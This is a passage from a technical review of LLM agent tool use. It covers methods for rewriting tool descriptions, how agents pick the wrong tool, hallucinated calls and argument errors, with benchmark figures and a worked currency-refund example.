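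Results with newer agents are mixed. Guo and colleagues tested EASYTOOL's instructions on StableToolBench with GPT-4.1, and the agent did worse than with the original descriptions. They attribute this to EASYTOOL's prompts, which Yuan and colleagues had tuned by hand for much older models. But on RestBench, a benchmark that uses the interfaces of a film database and Spotify, the same method raised the share of film queries completed from 49.5% to 52.5% and Spotify queries from 34.9% to 43.2%, compared with the original descriptions. So the age of the prompts can't be the whole explanation. A fixed template may suit some collections of tools better than others, because it can delete details that a tool needs and can't supply details that the original description lacked.

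### Training a model to rewrite descriptions

Later methods add information as well as removing it, and most base the additions on an agent's failures. This takes a lot of work when there are many tools, because for every new tool somebody has to invent realistic queries, run an agent on them, compare the results with the right answers and have a strong model revise the text. Running the agent may also be impossible, for example when a test call would send real money.

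Guo and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to rewrite descriptions without seeing any calls. Their method, Trace-Free+, works as follows.

1. They collected working tools from ToolBench and set aside 4,585 that appear in the test. That left 991 for training.
2. For the training tools, they generated 2,189 queries that each need several calls, where later calls depend on earlier ones, and ran an agent on them.
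3. They produced a target description for each training tool in two stages. A model first rewrote the original according to general guidelines, such as listing required parameters and input formats. It then added rules that the researchers had extracted from the agent's failures.
4. They trained the small model to produce these target descriptions. Early in training, most examples included a summary of how the agent's calls had gone. Later, 90% of the examples included only the original description and the schema, which is all that the model gets for a new tool.

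The fourth step relies on the idea that documentation gaps are similar across tools, so a model that has seen hundreds of them can often fill them in for a tool it has never seen. Guo and colleagues sort the additions into five kinds: when to use the tool, which other tool has to supply an argument, what the tool returns, which values a parameter accepts, and which parameters go together. In a check on finance and media tools, only 3.3% of the original descriptions covered when to use the tool, and 9.9% covered accepted values. After rewriting, those shares rose to 97.2% and 94.2%.

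The gains depend on the task. On StableToolBench queries that need several steps, GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% with the learned descriptions, against 33.5% with the originals and 41.5% with descriptions that followed only the general guidelines. On single-step queries, it completed 60.7% with the learned descriptions, slightly below the 61.6% with the guidelines alone. On RestBench, which was not used in training, the learned descriptions raised completion from 49.5% to 74.9% for films and from 34.9% to 49.3% for Spotify. A version trained without any summaries of calls reached only 57.7% on films, so the model evidently learned something from the early summaries that it could still use without them.

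In most of these tests, the software called the correct tool at every step regardless of the agent's choice, so one mistake couldn't affect the next step. This isolates the effect of each description but also raises scores above what an unassisted agent would get. In a separate experiment, the researchers did not correct the agent's mistakes and added up to 150 more tools to the registry. The learned descriptions improved completion by 61% relative to the originals, averaged across registry sizes. This was the largest gain in the study, which fits the idea that vague descriptions do the most harm when the agent has many tools to choose from.

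The main risk is that the small model invents things. One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The original description of a neighbourhood walkability tool called for a URL-encoded address, with spaces and special characters replaced by codes. The learned version requires that the address *not* be URL-encoded. That may well be an improvement, because the software around a tool often does the encoding itself, but the rewriting model had never called the tool and had no evidence for the change. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may make up constraints and that they haven't measured how often it does. An invented constraint is a misleading description of the kind that the MCP survey found in a third of servers, and it will look more authoritative than the vague text it replaced.

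### Learning from the agent's own failures

When test runs are feasible, an agent's failures can show directly what its documentation lacks. Lu and colleagues first tested whether all agents need the same information. They added or removed one of the 17 kinds of information at a time in the documentation for the 26 tools of WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. A single change moved the success rate by 6.3 points on average. With GPT-4o as the agent, only six of the 17 changes moved the success rate in the same direction in all three office domains that the paper presents. The direction also differed among GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 12 of the 17 changes. For example, removing the labels that mark parameters as optional hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 but helped Claude by 7.5 points.

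Lu and colleagues conclude that no fixed format suits every agent. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If each of the 17 changes helped or hurt at random, about four would still help in all three settings or hurt in all three. The study found six such changes across domains and five across models, barely more than expected by chance. Some of the apparent differences between models are therefore likely to be noise. The changes that consistently helped or hurt across domains are more informative. Adding restrictions on when to call a tool improved results in all three domains, by 0.75 to 11.25 points, and such restrictions are one of the two kinds of information that developers supply least often.

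Their method, DocsChisel, tailors the documentation to a particular agent. For each tool, it goes through these steps.

1. The agent attempts a set of queries that need the tool, using the original documentation, and the software keeps a record of every failure.
2. A language model compares each failure with the correct solution and names the kinds of information that may be responsible.
3. The model plans what to add, remove or reword, then writes a new version. It always starts from the original text, so that errors don't build up from one rewrite to the next.
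4. The agent tries again with the new version. The software checks whether queries that used to succeed now fail, and keeps the version as a candidate only if it does at least as well as the original on a separate set of queries.
5. After five rounds, the software picks the candidate with the highest success rate, or the shortest one if there is a tie.

The model also keeps notes on which edits have worked for other tools in the same domain. The success rate after five rounds was 76% higher with these notes than without them.

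The test covered 74 tools and 829 queries that DocsChisel hadn't used for rewriting, drawn from WorkBench and a second benchmark, API-Bank. On average, success was 96% higher than with the original documentation, and 46% higher than with the better of EASYTOOL and DRAFT in each setting. DRAFT is an earlier method that tests each tool in isolation and revises its description based on what the tool returns.

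These gains are relative, so a rise from 10% to 20% would count as a 100% improvement, and several domains started very low. In absolute terms, GPT-4o with DocsChisel's documentation chose exactly the right set of tools on 93.75% of the data-analysis queries but completed only 56.25% of them. Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to causes such as poor planning, random variation and incomplete requests.

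GPT-4o's results depended heavily on which model rewrote the documentation. It completed 56.25% of the tasks with documentation written by Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.63% with GLM-5's, and 21.25% with its own. The low score with its own documentation suggests that a model that struggles with a tool is also bad at working out why.

### One rewrite or many

DocsChisel takes nearly 13 minutes per tool, mostly because it re-runs the agent repeatedly. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) question whether such repetition is worthwhile. They work at Microsoft on a group-chat assistant that sends each request to one or more of nine skills, such as searching for people, checking a calendar or writing a report. Each skill is in effect a large tool, and the assistant chooses which to use from their descriptions.

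They measured the choices with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of requests sent to a skill that belonged there, and R (recall) is the share of requests belonging to a skill that reached it. The score is high only if both are. Their pipeline has a model write a description from the skill's name, collects requests that the assistant wrongly sent to the skill or failed to send, and has the model revise the text in light of these mistakes. In one version it does this up to ten times. In the other it does so once, with all the mistakes in a single prompt.

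On 372 test requests, the assistant scored 79.4% with descriptions that employees had tuned by hand. Both automatic versions averaged 79.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even the first draft, written from only the skill's name, scored 78.4%. However, the researchers replaced only one of the nine descriptions at a time, which limited how much any rewrite could change the overall score. Tuning a skill by hand took 120 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for the pipeline, but they timed only one skill.

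The more convincing evidence comes from ToolBench, where the original descriptions are much worse. The model chose among 20 tools that a search had retrieved from about 16,000. One round of rewriting raised F1 by 4.45 points, ten rounds by 4.65 and thirty by 5.07. The results hardly changed when the model saw all the mistakes instead of five, or when it also revised the description of the tool that had caused the confusion.

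DocsChisel's success rate, by contrast, was 80% higher after five rounds than after one, but the two studies measure different things. Zhou and colleagues look only at which tool the model chooses, while DocsChisel's success rate also depends on the arguments and everything that follows. DocsChisel's accuracy in choosing tools rose by only 14.5% from the first round to the fifth. Together, the studies suggest that one rewrite is enough to distinguish a tool from similar ones, but that explaining how to use it correctly takes more attempts.

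Rewriting descriptions can't help when the tools themselves overlap. In the Microsoft assistant, one skill retrieves internal information, some of it about people, and another searches for people, so for some requests neither skill is clearly the right choice. Zhou and colleagues propose that tools may overlap if rewriting greatly improves the score on the training requests but not on new ones. They name two skills with this pattern and report that neither rewritten description beat the hand-tuned one on the test, but their results table shows both slightly ahead. The advice to merge or redefine overlapping tools is still sensible, but two skills are too few to validate this warning sign.

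### How much to write, and for which model

The model rereads the documentation at every step, so longer documentation uses more tokens each time. DocsChisel's versions average 189 tokens, 37 more than the originals. That is trivial for the three tools in the refund example, but for a registry of 150 tools it adds about 5,500 tokens per step, or 55,000 over a ten-step task. It is less clear whether the extra text also confuses the model. In the MCP experiment, conciseness had the smallest effect of the four headings, and no detectable effect on the vaguest queries. Content seems to matter more than length. For example, "Use this tool for past dates only" is worth including if there is another tool for looking up rates, but a paragraph on how the service collects its rates probably isn't.

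However, adding text to a tool's description without evidence of a problem can do harm. When Zhou and colleagues gave the model a short fixed list of ToolBench tools for each query, replacing the original descriptions with a language model's first drafts lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points. When the system had to retrieve tools from the whole collection, such drafts raised F1 by 1.5 to 2.1 points. A fuller description gives a search more text to match, but on a short list, where the original descriptions already scored about 91%, it can make tools harder to tell apart. Descriptions tuned on short lists gained at most one point when used for retrieval, compared with 3.7 to 4.5 points for descriptions tuned in the retrieval setting.

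Using a rewritten description with a different model looks safer. Guo and colleagues gave the same learned descriptions to several agents, and all of them improved. On a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the largest gains were 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 points for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. On RestBench, the descriptions raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, from 54.1% to 62.1%. Training Qwen3-4B to use tools raised its RestBench score by less than a point, because it had trained on different tools. Combining that training with the learned descriptions brought the score to 62.9%.

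This doesn't rule out Lu and colleagues' finding that models differ in what they need, since a description can help every model without being the best one for any of them. For most developers, it is probably most practical to start with general guidelines, revise once based on real mistakes, and run repeated rounds of revision only if the agent picks the right tool but still fails. With any of these methods, developers still need to check the rewritten description against the tool itself. For example, a test that counts only how often the agent picks `issue_refund` would miss that the new text gives the amount in the wrong unit.

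## Choosing the wrong tool

An agent can choose the wrong tool even when the documentation is clear. In the refund task, `get_exchange_rate` and `get_live_rate` both take two currencies and return a single number. The only clue in the request about which to use is that the customer wants the rate on the day of purchase. An agent that overlooks this calls `get_live_rate` and refunds 92.00 dollars instead of 88.00.

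### How selection works

When the whole registry is in the context, the model chooses a tool by writing its name one token at a time, with no separate lookup step. Each token depends on everything in the context, including things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the tools.

For large registries, developers usually add a retriever, which scores every tool by how closely its documentation matches the request and passes only the K best to the model. Some retrievers count shared words, as the standard search formula BM25 does. Others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar meanings get similar numbers. In *Dynamic ReAct* (2025), the agent runs the search itself and then chooses which tools to load. *Dynamic ReAct* also tested giving a second language model all the descriptions to search, but they exceeded that model's context at a few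 hundred tools.

When a retriever shortlists tools for the model, the agent can miss the correct tool at either step. If the shortlist includes the correct tool for a share r of requests, and the model picks it in a share s of those cases, the agent chooses correctly for r × s of all requests. With r = 0.90 and s = 0.95, that is 85.5%, and improving the model alone can't raise it above 90%.

Selection can fail in four ways.

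| Failure | Refund example | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks a similar tool | It calls `get_live_rate` | A plausible rate |
| The agent invents a tool | It calls `get_historical_rate`, which isn't in the registry | An error, if the client passes it on |
| The agent calls a tool when none fits | The registry has no tool for past rates, so it uses today's | A plausible rate |
| The agent calls no tool when it needs one | It recalls a rate of 1.12 and refunds 89.60 dollars | Nothing |

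Software can catch an invented tool by looking up its name in the registry. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that selection methods don't do this, because they only try to improve the choice among real tools. It proposes a separate check before the software decides whether to permit a call. That check wouldn't stop a call to `get_live_rate`, because that tool is real.

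### Unneeded calls and missing calls

In one part of BFCL, all the available tools are irrelevant and the model should answer in plain text. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models did so in 80.2% of cases on average and called an irrelevant tool in the rest. Error rates among open-source models reached 37.5%.

A possible reason is that the details in a request often fit an irrelevant tool's parameters. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks about PlayStation games when the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games. In the refund task, EUR and USD fit `get_live_rate`, and the only sign of trouble is that the tool has no date parameter. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, counts an agent as correct only if it says that it can't complete the task with the tools it has, so an agent that refunded at today's rate without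 comment would fail.

Missing calls are harder to measure, because an agent can sometimes manage without the tool. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) gave agents that operate a desktop computer 158 tools as an alternative to clicking and typing. It counted the tasks that an agent completed while using tools where human reviewers thought they would help and avoiding them elsewhere. The best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did this on 36.3% of tasks. Jia and colleagues call this a low rate of tool use, but the model completed only 43.3% of the tasks by any means, so most of the shortfall comes from tasks it failed rather than from successes in which it ignored a useful tool.

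### A taxonomy of tool hallucination

*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides tool hallucinations into selection errors and usage errors, each with two subtypes. The refund examples are invented.

| Type | Subtype | Definition | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Type | The tool has nothing to do with the task or doesn't exist | The agent calls a translation tool |
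| Selection | Timing | The agent repeats a call with identical inputs and outputs | It requests the rate for 2 March twice |
| Usage | Format | The call has invalid JSON, a wrong or missing parameter, or a value of the wrong data type | It sends `day` instead of `date` |
| Usage | Content | The agent makes up an argument | It invents an order number |

Fixed rules detect the format errors. GPT-4o judges whether a tool is relevant and whether the arguments come from the user's request, and human reviewers found it accurate 92.7% of the time. The hallucination rate for a task is

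H = (hallucinated calls) / (all calls)

or zero if the agent makes no calls, and the overall figure is the average over tasks. An agent that never calls a tool would therefore have a perfect rate. Choosing `get_live_rate` over `get_exchange_rate` also fits the taxonomy badly, because the tool is wrong but clearly related to the task.

Xu and colleagues add a reliable pass rate, which is the ordinary pass rate minus the share of tasks whose result depended on a hallucinated call. Their benchmark combines 348 tasks from StableToolBench with 262 versions that lack necessary details and 348 with irrelevant tools. Almost two-thirds of the tasks are designed to have no correct call, so hallucination rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

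### Training a model to hold back

Xu and colleagues argue that models hallucinate tool calls partly because they are trained without an alternative. If the tools don't fit or the user has left out necessary information, every available call is wrong. Their method, Relign, uses two stages of training and adds two "indecisive" actions, which let the model ask for different tools or ask the user a question.

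1. The model learns from 10,000 ToolBench examples. The researchers leave 4,000 unchanged, replace the tools in 3,000 and remove necessary details from the other 3,000. In the altered examples, the correct response is one of the new actions.
2. The model attempts tasks, producing ten alternatives each time, and GPT-4o sorts them into correct calls, indecisive actions and hallucinated calls. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, then teaches it to prefer correct calls to indecisive actions, and indecisive actions to hallucinated calls.

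| Model | Reliable pass rate | Hallucination rate | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA, 7B | 62.5% | 56.5% | 3.7 |
| with Relign | 69.1% | 18.3% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 65.3% | 50.8% | 2.2 |
| with Relign | 77.2% | 14.6% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 65.1% | 49.2% | 2.4 |
| with Relign | 73.0% | 17.6% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 74.8% | 8.3% | 1.4 |

Most of the reduction came from the first stage, which on its own cut Llama's hallucination rate to 23.4%, whereas preference training alone lowered it only to 46.1%. This makes sense because a model can't learn to prefer an action it never produces.

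The test is somewhat biased towards the method because the researchers altered the training and test tasks in the same two ways, and GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results. The gains were smaller on APIBench, a separate benchmark. On its tasks using models from Hugging Face, an online library, Relign with BM25 retrieval reduced Llama's hallucination rate from 9.7% to 6.4% and raised the share of correct calls from 14.3% to 15.7%. When the researchers supplied the right documentation directly, Llama made 87.8% of its calls correctly even without Relign, so the retriever mattered far more than the training.

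### Recovering from an unrelated tool

Relign tries to prevent wrong tool calls, while Xiong and colleagues tested what happens after one. To plant a wrong call, they picked a tool at random from outside the scope of the query. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | Without the wrong call | With it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.1 | 79.6 | 2.5 |
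| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.2 | 74.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74.2 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 73.1 | 73.1 | 0.1 or less |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 75.5 | 61.1 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 81.8 | 72.9 | 8.9 |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 71.9 | 64.4 | 7.5 |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 75.3 | 70.7 | 4.6 |

Most models recovered well, and the larger model in each open-source family lost less than the smaller one. Xiong and colleagues report a loss of under 8% from wrong tools, but both Llama models lost more than that. GPT-4o's loss amounts to about four of the 200 trajectories.

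The test makes the mistake unusually easy to notice. If an agent needs an exchange rate and a tool returns a weather forecast, the response is obviously off-topic and the agent still has no rate. But mistakenly calling `get_live_rate` is a silent error, which the agent could find only by checking the name of the tool it called against the customer's request. The small drops suggest that agents can recover from an irrelevant call, but they don't show that agents would notice they had called a near-duplicate of the right tool.

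### Renamed tools and close siblings

The near-duplicates in *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) include tools with the same name on different servers, tools on the same server that do related jobs, and decoys that offer a tempting but wrong shortcut. The benchmark also has read-only tasks on servers with destructive tools, where a wrong choice could delete something.

On ToolRobustBench, average success was 0.930 when Zheng and colleagues renamed the tools and 0.927 when they made the descriptions more abstract. It was about 0.90 when they made tools resemble related ones, calculated from the average of 0.918 across all three changes. Each model's score covers the three changes combined.

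| Model | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.931 | 0.968 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.903 | 0.958 |
| Qwen-Plus | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.847 | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.979 | 0.903 | 0.819 | 0.900 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.986 | 0.875 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.729 | 0.856 |

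Light changes, such as a readable new name, had little effect. Heavy ones, such as an internal code name, caused GPT-5.4-mini to fail more than a quarter of its tasks, though adding familiar aliases helped it considerably. Wrong tool choices caused 89.1% of the failures in this family. The main experiment used only 16 tools, so these scores are also weak evidence about larger registries, which have more similar tools to confuse.

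### Larger registries

The first problem with a large registry is that its tool definitions may not fit in the model's context. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* that Claude Opus 4.5's context could hold 125 of Alibaba Cloud's tools and Gemini 3 Flash's 774, but one of the company's security services needs 921. Alibaba's definitions are long, at up to about 1,400 tokens each, so the same contexts would hold more tools from registries with shorter definitions.

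Accuracy falls well before the context is full. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% when artificial distractors brought the total to 120. Cutting the list to 43 tools, based on an earlier round of requests, raised accuracy to 59.8%, recovering a little over half of the loss. Li and colleagues also found that the share of requests for which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as they added tools.

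*Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) tests Amazon's small Nova Micro model on a much wider range, from 10 to 7,278 tools. Putting every tool in the context worked up to about 500 tools. Beyond that, accuracy fell by about 13 points each time the number of tools doubled, and it ended at 12%, down from 85%. Part of the drop occurred because the largest registries exceeded the experiment's limit on prompt length, so the software cut off the alphabetical list and silently dropped 4,023 of the 7,278 tools. Accuracy fell less steeply, from 81% to 39%, with a pipeline that retrieved 15 candidates and had a model rank them. When the right tool was among the candidates, the model ranked it first 70% to 87% of the time at every size, so most of the pipeline's decline came from the retriever.

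Similar tools make both retrieval and selection harder. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), which deals with scientific calculations, describes how near-identical calculators can keep the right one off the shortlist. If the right one does make the list, the others in the context make it harder to select. In *LiveMCPBench* (2025), which tested 12 models with 527 tools, retrieval was the main bottleneck.

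### How much a shortlist recovers

Retrieval can work very well when developers adapt it to their tools. Li and colleagues combined embeddings with word matching to search a registry of thousands of tools, and reached 98% recall in the top 15 results. In production, they also rewrote users' requests using rules about the company's products, which raised recommendation accuracy from 80.8% to 99.7%.

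A simpler approach is to group tools by application. Jia and colleagues' default setup gives the agent only the tools for the application it is using. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 158 tools instead, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and most of the drop came from tasks where tools would have helped.

But a shortlist can leave out a tool the agent needs. *TRACER* (2026) reports that showing only 5 of 128 tools improved tool selection for three of four models, including a 4.7-point gain for GPT-5.4. On a banking benchmark, however, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 scored 3.4 and 2.1 points higher with the full registry than with the best shortlist.

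Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, study how long the list should be. A longer list is more likely to contain the right tool, but so is a longer random list. They therefore measure a retriever in bits over random:

B = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is how often a list of K tools, chosen from N candidates, contains the right tool, and P_rand is how often it would do so by chance. If only one tool is right, P_rand is K/N. In a ToolBench test with 50 candidates, a list of five contained the right tool 64.7% of the time, against 10% by chance, so log2(P_obs/P_rand) was about 2.7 bits. A list of 20 contained it 77.3% of the time, against 40% by chance, or just under one bit.

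Repantis and colleagues used this measure to train a small program that chooses K for each request. On 370 functions from BFCL, the program's lists averaged 7.4 tools and included the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the correct tool 93.1% of the time when choosing from these lists, against 87.1% with a fixed list of five. Some of that gain may be automatic, because a model can't pick a wrong tool from a list that contains only the right one. On ToolBench, fixed lists of five included slightly more of the right tools overall, but none that the retriever had ranked sixth or lower. The program's lists included 16.7% of the right tools ranked sixth to twentieth.

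Models can choose the wrong tool even from a short list. *MCP-Flow* (2025) gave models ten tools to choose from. On servers that were new to the paper's own trained models, GPT-4o picked correctly 81.4% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 72.6%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on similar MCP tasks reached 98.4%.

### The order of the list

When two tools look equally suitable, many models choose the one listed first. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) gave five models pairs of tools for placing an order that differed only in the tool's or the server's name. All five picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials. A clear difference in the parameters could outweigh position. The GPT model chose the tool with separate top-level parameters 97% of the time, regardless of which tool was listed first.

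The bias can also favour the second tool. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose the first of two identical listings 72 percentage points more often than the second. But when one listing praised a tool whose stated limit was too small for the request, one of those models strongly favoured whichever tool came second.

This bias doesn't affect the result if two tools are interchangeable. But if `get_live_rate` comes first in the list and both rate tools have vague descriptions, the bias could make every refund wrong. It can also distort experiments, so *BiasBusters* (2025) runs each query five times with the list rotated, and *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tests each pair of tools in both orders.

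Evidence from full tasks is more limited. When Jia and colleagues shuffled their normally alphabetical tool list, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 20.5% to 22.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the 111 tasks for which reviewers had found no helpful tool. On the tasks where choosing the right tool should matter most, the success rate barely changed, from 24.9% to 24.7%.

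## Filling in the wrong arguments

After choosing the right tool, an agent still has to fill in its parameters. The refund task takes six arguments across two calls, and a mistake in any of them can send the wrong amount, refund the wrong order or prevent the refund. Some of these mistakes come from choosing the wrong tool (`get_live_rate`, for example, has no date parameter), but most can also happen with the right one.

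### Where an argument comes from

An argument can come from the user's request and its attached records, from the tool's documentation, from an earlier tool response, or from the model's guess.

| Argument | Where the agent should get it | One way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `base`: EUR | The order record | Enter the currency of the refund |
| `quote`: USD | The customer's request | Enter "dollars", which the tool doesn't accept |
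| `date`: 2026-03-02 | The day from the order record, the format from the documentation | Swap day and month |
| `order_id`: A-1047 | The order record | Copy a digit wrongly |
| `amount`: 88.00 | The rate from the earlier response, times the price | Multiply by the wrong rate |
| `currency`: USD | The customer's request | Leave it as EUR |

A model can sometimes guess an argument correctly. If a tool requires a two-letter country code and the user writes "Japan", the model can supply JP from general knowledge. But a customer's purchase date has to be given to the model, and a date it invents looks the same as one copied from its input. Software between the model and the tool can also change an argument after the model writes it, so a wrong value in the tool's log may not be the model's error.

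### The swapped currencies

Suppose the agent calls `get_exchange_rate("USD", "EUR", "2026-03-02")`. The tool returns the number of euros that one dollar bought on that day, and the agent multiplies the price by it:

1 / 1.10 ≈ 0.9091

80.00 × 0.9091 ≈ 72.73

The customer gets 72.73 dollars instead of 88.00, and no error appears. Both currencies are on the schema's list, the date is right, and 0.9091 is a true exchange rate for 2 March, but it is the rate for converting in the opposite direction.

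At an exchange rate of r, the correct refund on a price P is P × r and the swapped one is P / r, so the swap divides the refund by r², which is 1.21 here. If the shop also paid refunds in yen, at 160 to the euro, the same mistake would produce a refund of half a yen instead of 12,800 yen, and an agent might well notice. The swap is much harder to notice when the rate is close to 1.

### Five kinds of argument error

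*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Qian Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how arguments go wrong. Three annotators read trajectories from ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, and grouped the errors until they agreed almost perfectly on the categories. The examples are from this study.

| Category | What the model does | Example | Error message in the example? |
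|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Leaves out a parameter that the task needs | Asked for the likely gender of an Alex from the United States, it sends only the name | No |
| Redundant information | Adds a restriction that the user didn't ask for | It limits a job search to the United States | No |
| Hallucinated name | Uses a parameter that the tool doesn't have | It sends `page_size` to get page 5 of a forum | Yes |
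| Task deviation | Sends a value that doesn't fit the user's request | Asked for the first three papers on dark matter, it invents the paper IDs 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Yes |
| Specification mismatch | Sends a value that breaks the documented rules | It enters "world" as a region | Yes |

Task deviation covers the swapped currencies and the swapped date. The dark-matter example happened to produce an error message, but a deviating value is often valid and produces none. In another example from the study, a user wants search suggestions for Australia. The call fails if the model enters "Australia", because the tool requires the abbreviation AU, but it succeeds if the model enters "US" and returns suggestions for the wrong country.

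It is less clear how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The study's introduction reports argument problems in 44% of simple requests and 48% of complex ones, but the work it cites for these figures appears from its title to be about denial-of-service attacks on language models.

### Fifteen changes to the input

To find out what causes these errors, the researchers changed one input at a time in correct trajectories. They counted a failure whenever the new arguments differed from the originals in one of the five ways. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus on 600 trajectories each, with 9,000 altered cases per model.

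| Input | Changes |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Remove the descriptions of required parameters; remove the examples; substitute descriptions from unrelated tools; change the data types; swap two descriptions; reorder the descriptions |
| Request | Remove the first detail; remove the last detail; replace details with complicated phrases; add similar but irrelevant details |
| Earlier response | Make the field names meaningless; add a prefix to IDs; rewrite the field names in camel case; rewrite them with underscores; break the JSON |

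Task deviation was the most common failure under most of these changes. The figures are percentages of cases.

| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field names in camel case | 19.0 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Parameter descriptions removed | 19.0 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Descriptions from unrelated tools | 27.8 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| Wrong data types | 46.0 | 49.0 | 37.8 | 14.2 |
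| First detail of the request removed | 58.2 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 41.7 |

The study doesn't report a second run with unchanged inputs, so the first row has to serve as a rough baseline, since writing `orderId` instead of `order_id` in a response should hardly matter. Both GPT models still deviated in about a fifth of these cases, probably because they don't act identically from run to run. Removing the parameter descriptions did not make the GPT models deviate more often than this, but it made GPT-4o-mini and ToolLLaMA leave out more arguments than any other change did.

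Wrong data types caused specification mismatches in 20.5% to 24.0% of cases, while no other change caused them in more than 7.3% of cases for any model. Breaking the JSON of an earlier response had only small effects on the arguments, but GPT-4o-mini's task accuracy was 56.3% with this change, compared with about 85% under the other changes to responses. The model probably went wrong in those cases when it wrote its final answer.

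Removing a detail from the request produced the most task deviation. The models made up the missing detail and the tools accepted it, so nearly all of the deviation occurred without an error. In three of the four models, more than half of the cases deviated, but about 96% to 98% of tool calls still counted as successful.

In many of these cases, however, the agent couldn't have recovered the missing detail. An agent that isn't told the day of purchase can't reproduce the original call, and it had no chance to ask because the test used single-turn conversations. The high failure rates therefore show that the models invented arguments when they should have stopped, not that they overlooked available information. In some cases the agent could still recover the detail, because the request contained it twice, as in "Japanese language (ja)", or because another tool could look it up.

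*Butterfly Effects* attributes hallucinated parameter names to the models themselves and the other four kinds of error mainly to the input. The evidence that the input causes those four is good where the researchers changed data types or removed details. The paper attributes hallucinated names to the models because they stayed rare whatever the researchers changed, at no more than 3.7% of cases. But none of the 15 changes altered the parameter names in the documentation, which are the input most likely to matter. These errors might well be more common in a registry where one search tool has a parameter named `q` and another has the same parameter named `query`.

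More than half of the failed cases showed several kinds of error. Of the failures that followed a redundant argument, 72% were task deviations, but this overstates the connection because task deviation is the most common failure anyway. No further failure followed a hallucinated name, perhaps because the tool rejects such a call at once, though there were few such cases.

### Recovering from a wrong argument

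In the planted-error tests described earlier, Xiong and colleagues measured how well agents recover after such a mistake. The planted calls used the right tool, but with no arguments, a slightly wrong parameter name or a randomly altered value. The figures are the drops in each model's completion rate, in percentage points.

| Model | No arguments | Wrong name | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
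| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.6 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 5.3 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 11.7 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 13.0 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

(For the smaller Qwen2.5 and wrong names, the paper prints a drop of 9.4, but its completion rates of 64.8% and 56.4% differ by 8.4.)

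Only 8 of the 27 drops in success caused by wrong arguments are larger than 12 points. All eight belong to open models, and no GPT model lost more than 6.2 points in any test. Relative to each model's starting rate, 13 of the 27 drops exceed 12%. Neither count is a majority, contrary to the paper's claim that success drops by over 12% in most cases.

The paper's claim about model size is better supported, but only partly. For Qwen2.5, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters nearly removed the loss from empty calls but barely changed the loss from wrong values. The other two families don't show that contrast. The larger Llama-3.1 improved by 2.5 points on empty calls and 2.4 on wrong values, and the larger InternLM2.5 by 2.2 and 3.0. In all three families, the larger model improved most on wrong names, by 5.0 to 8.9 points.

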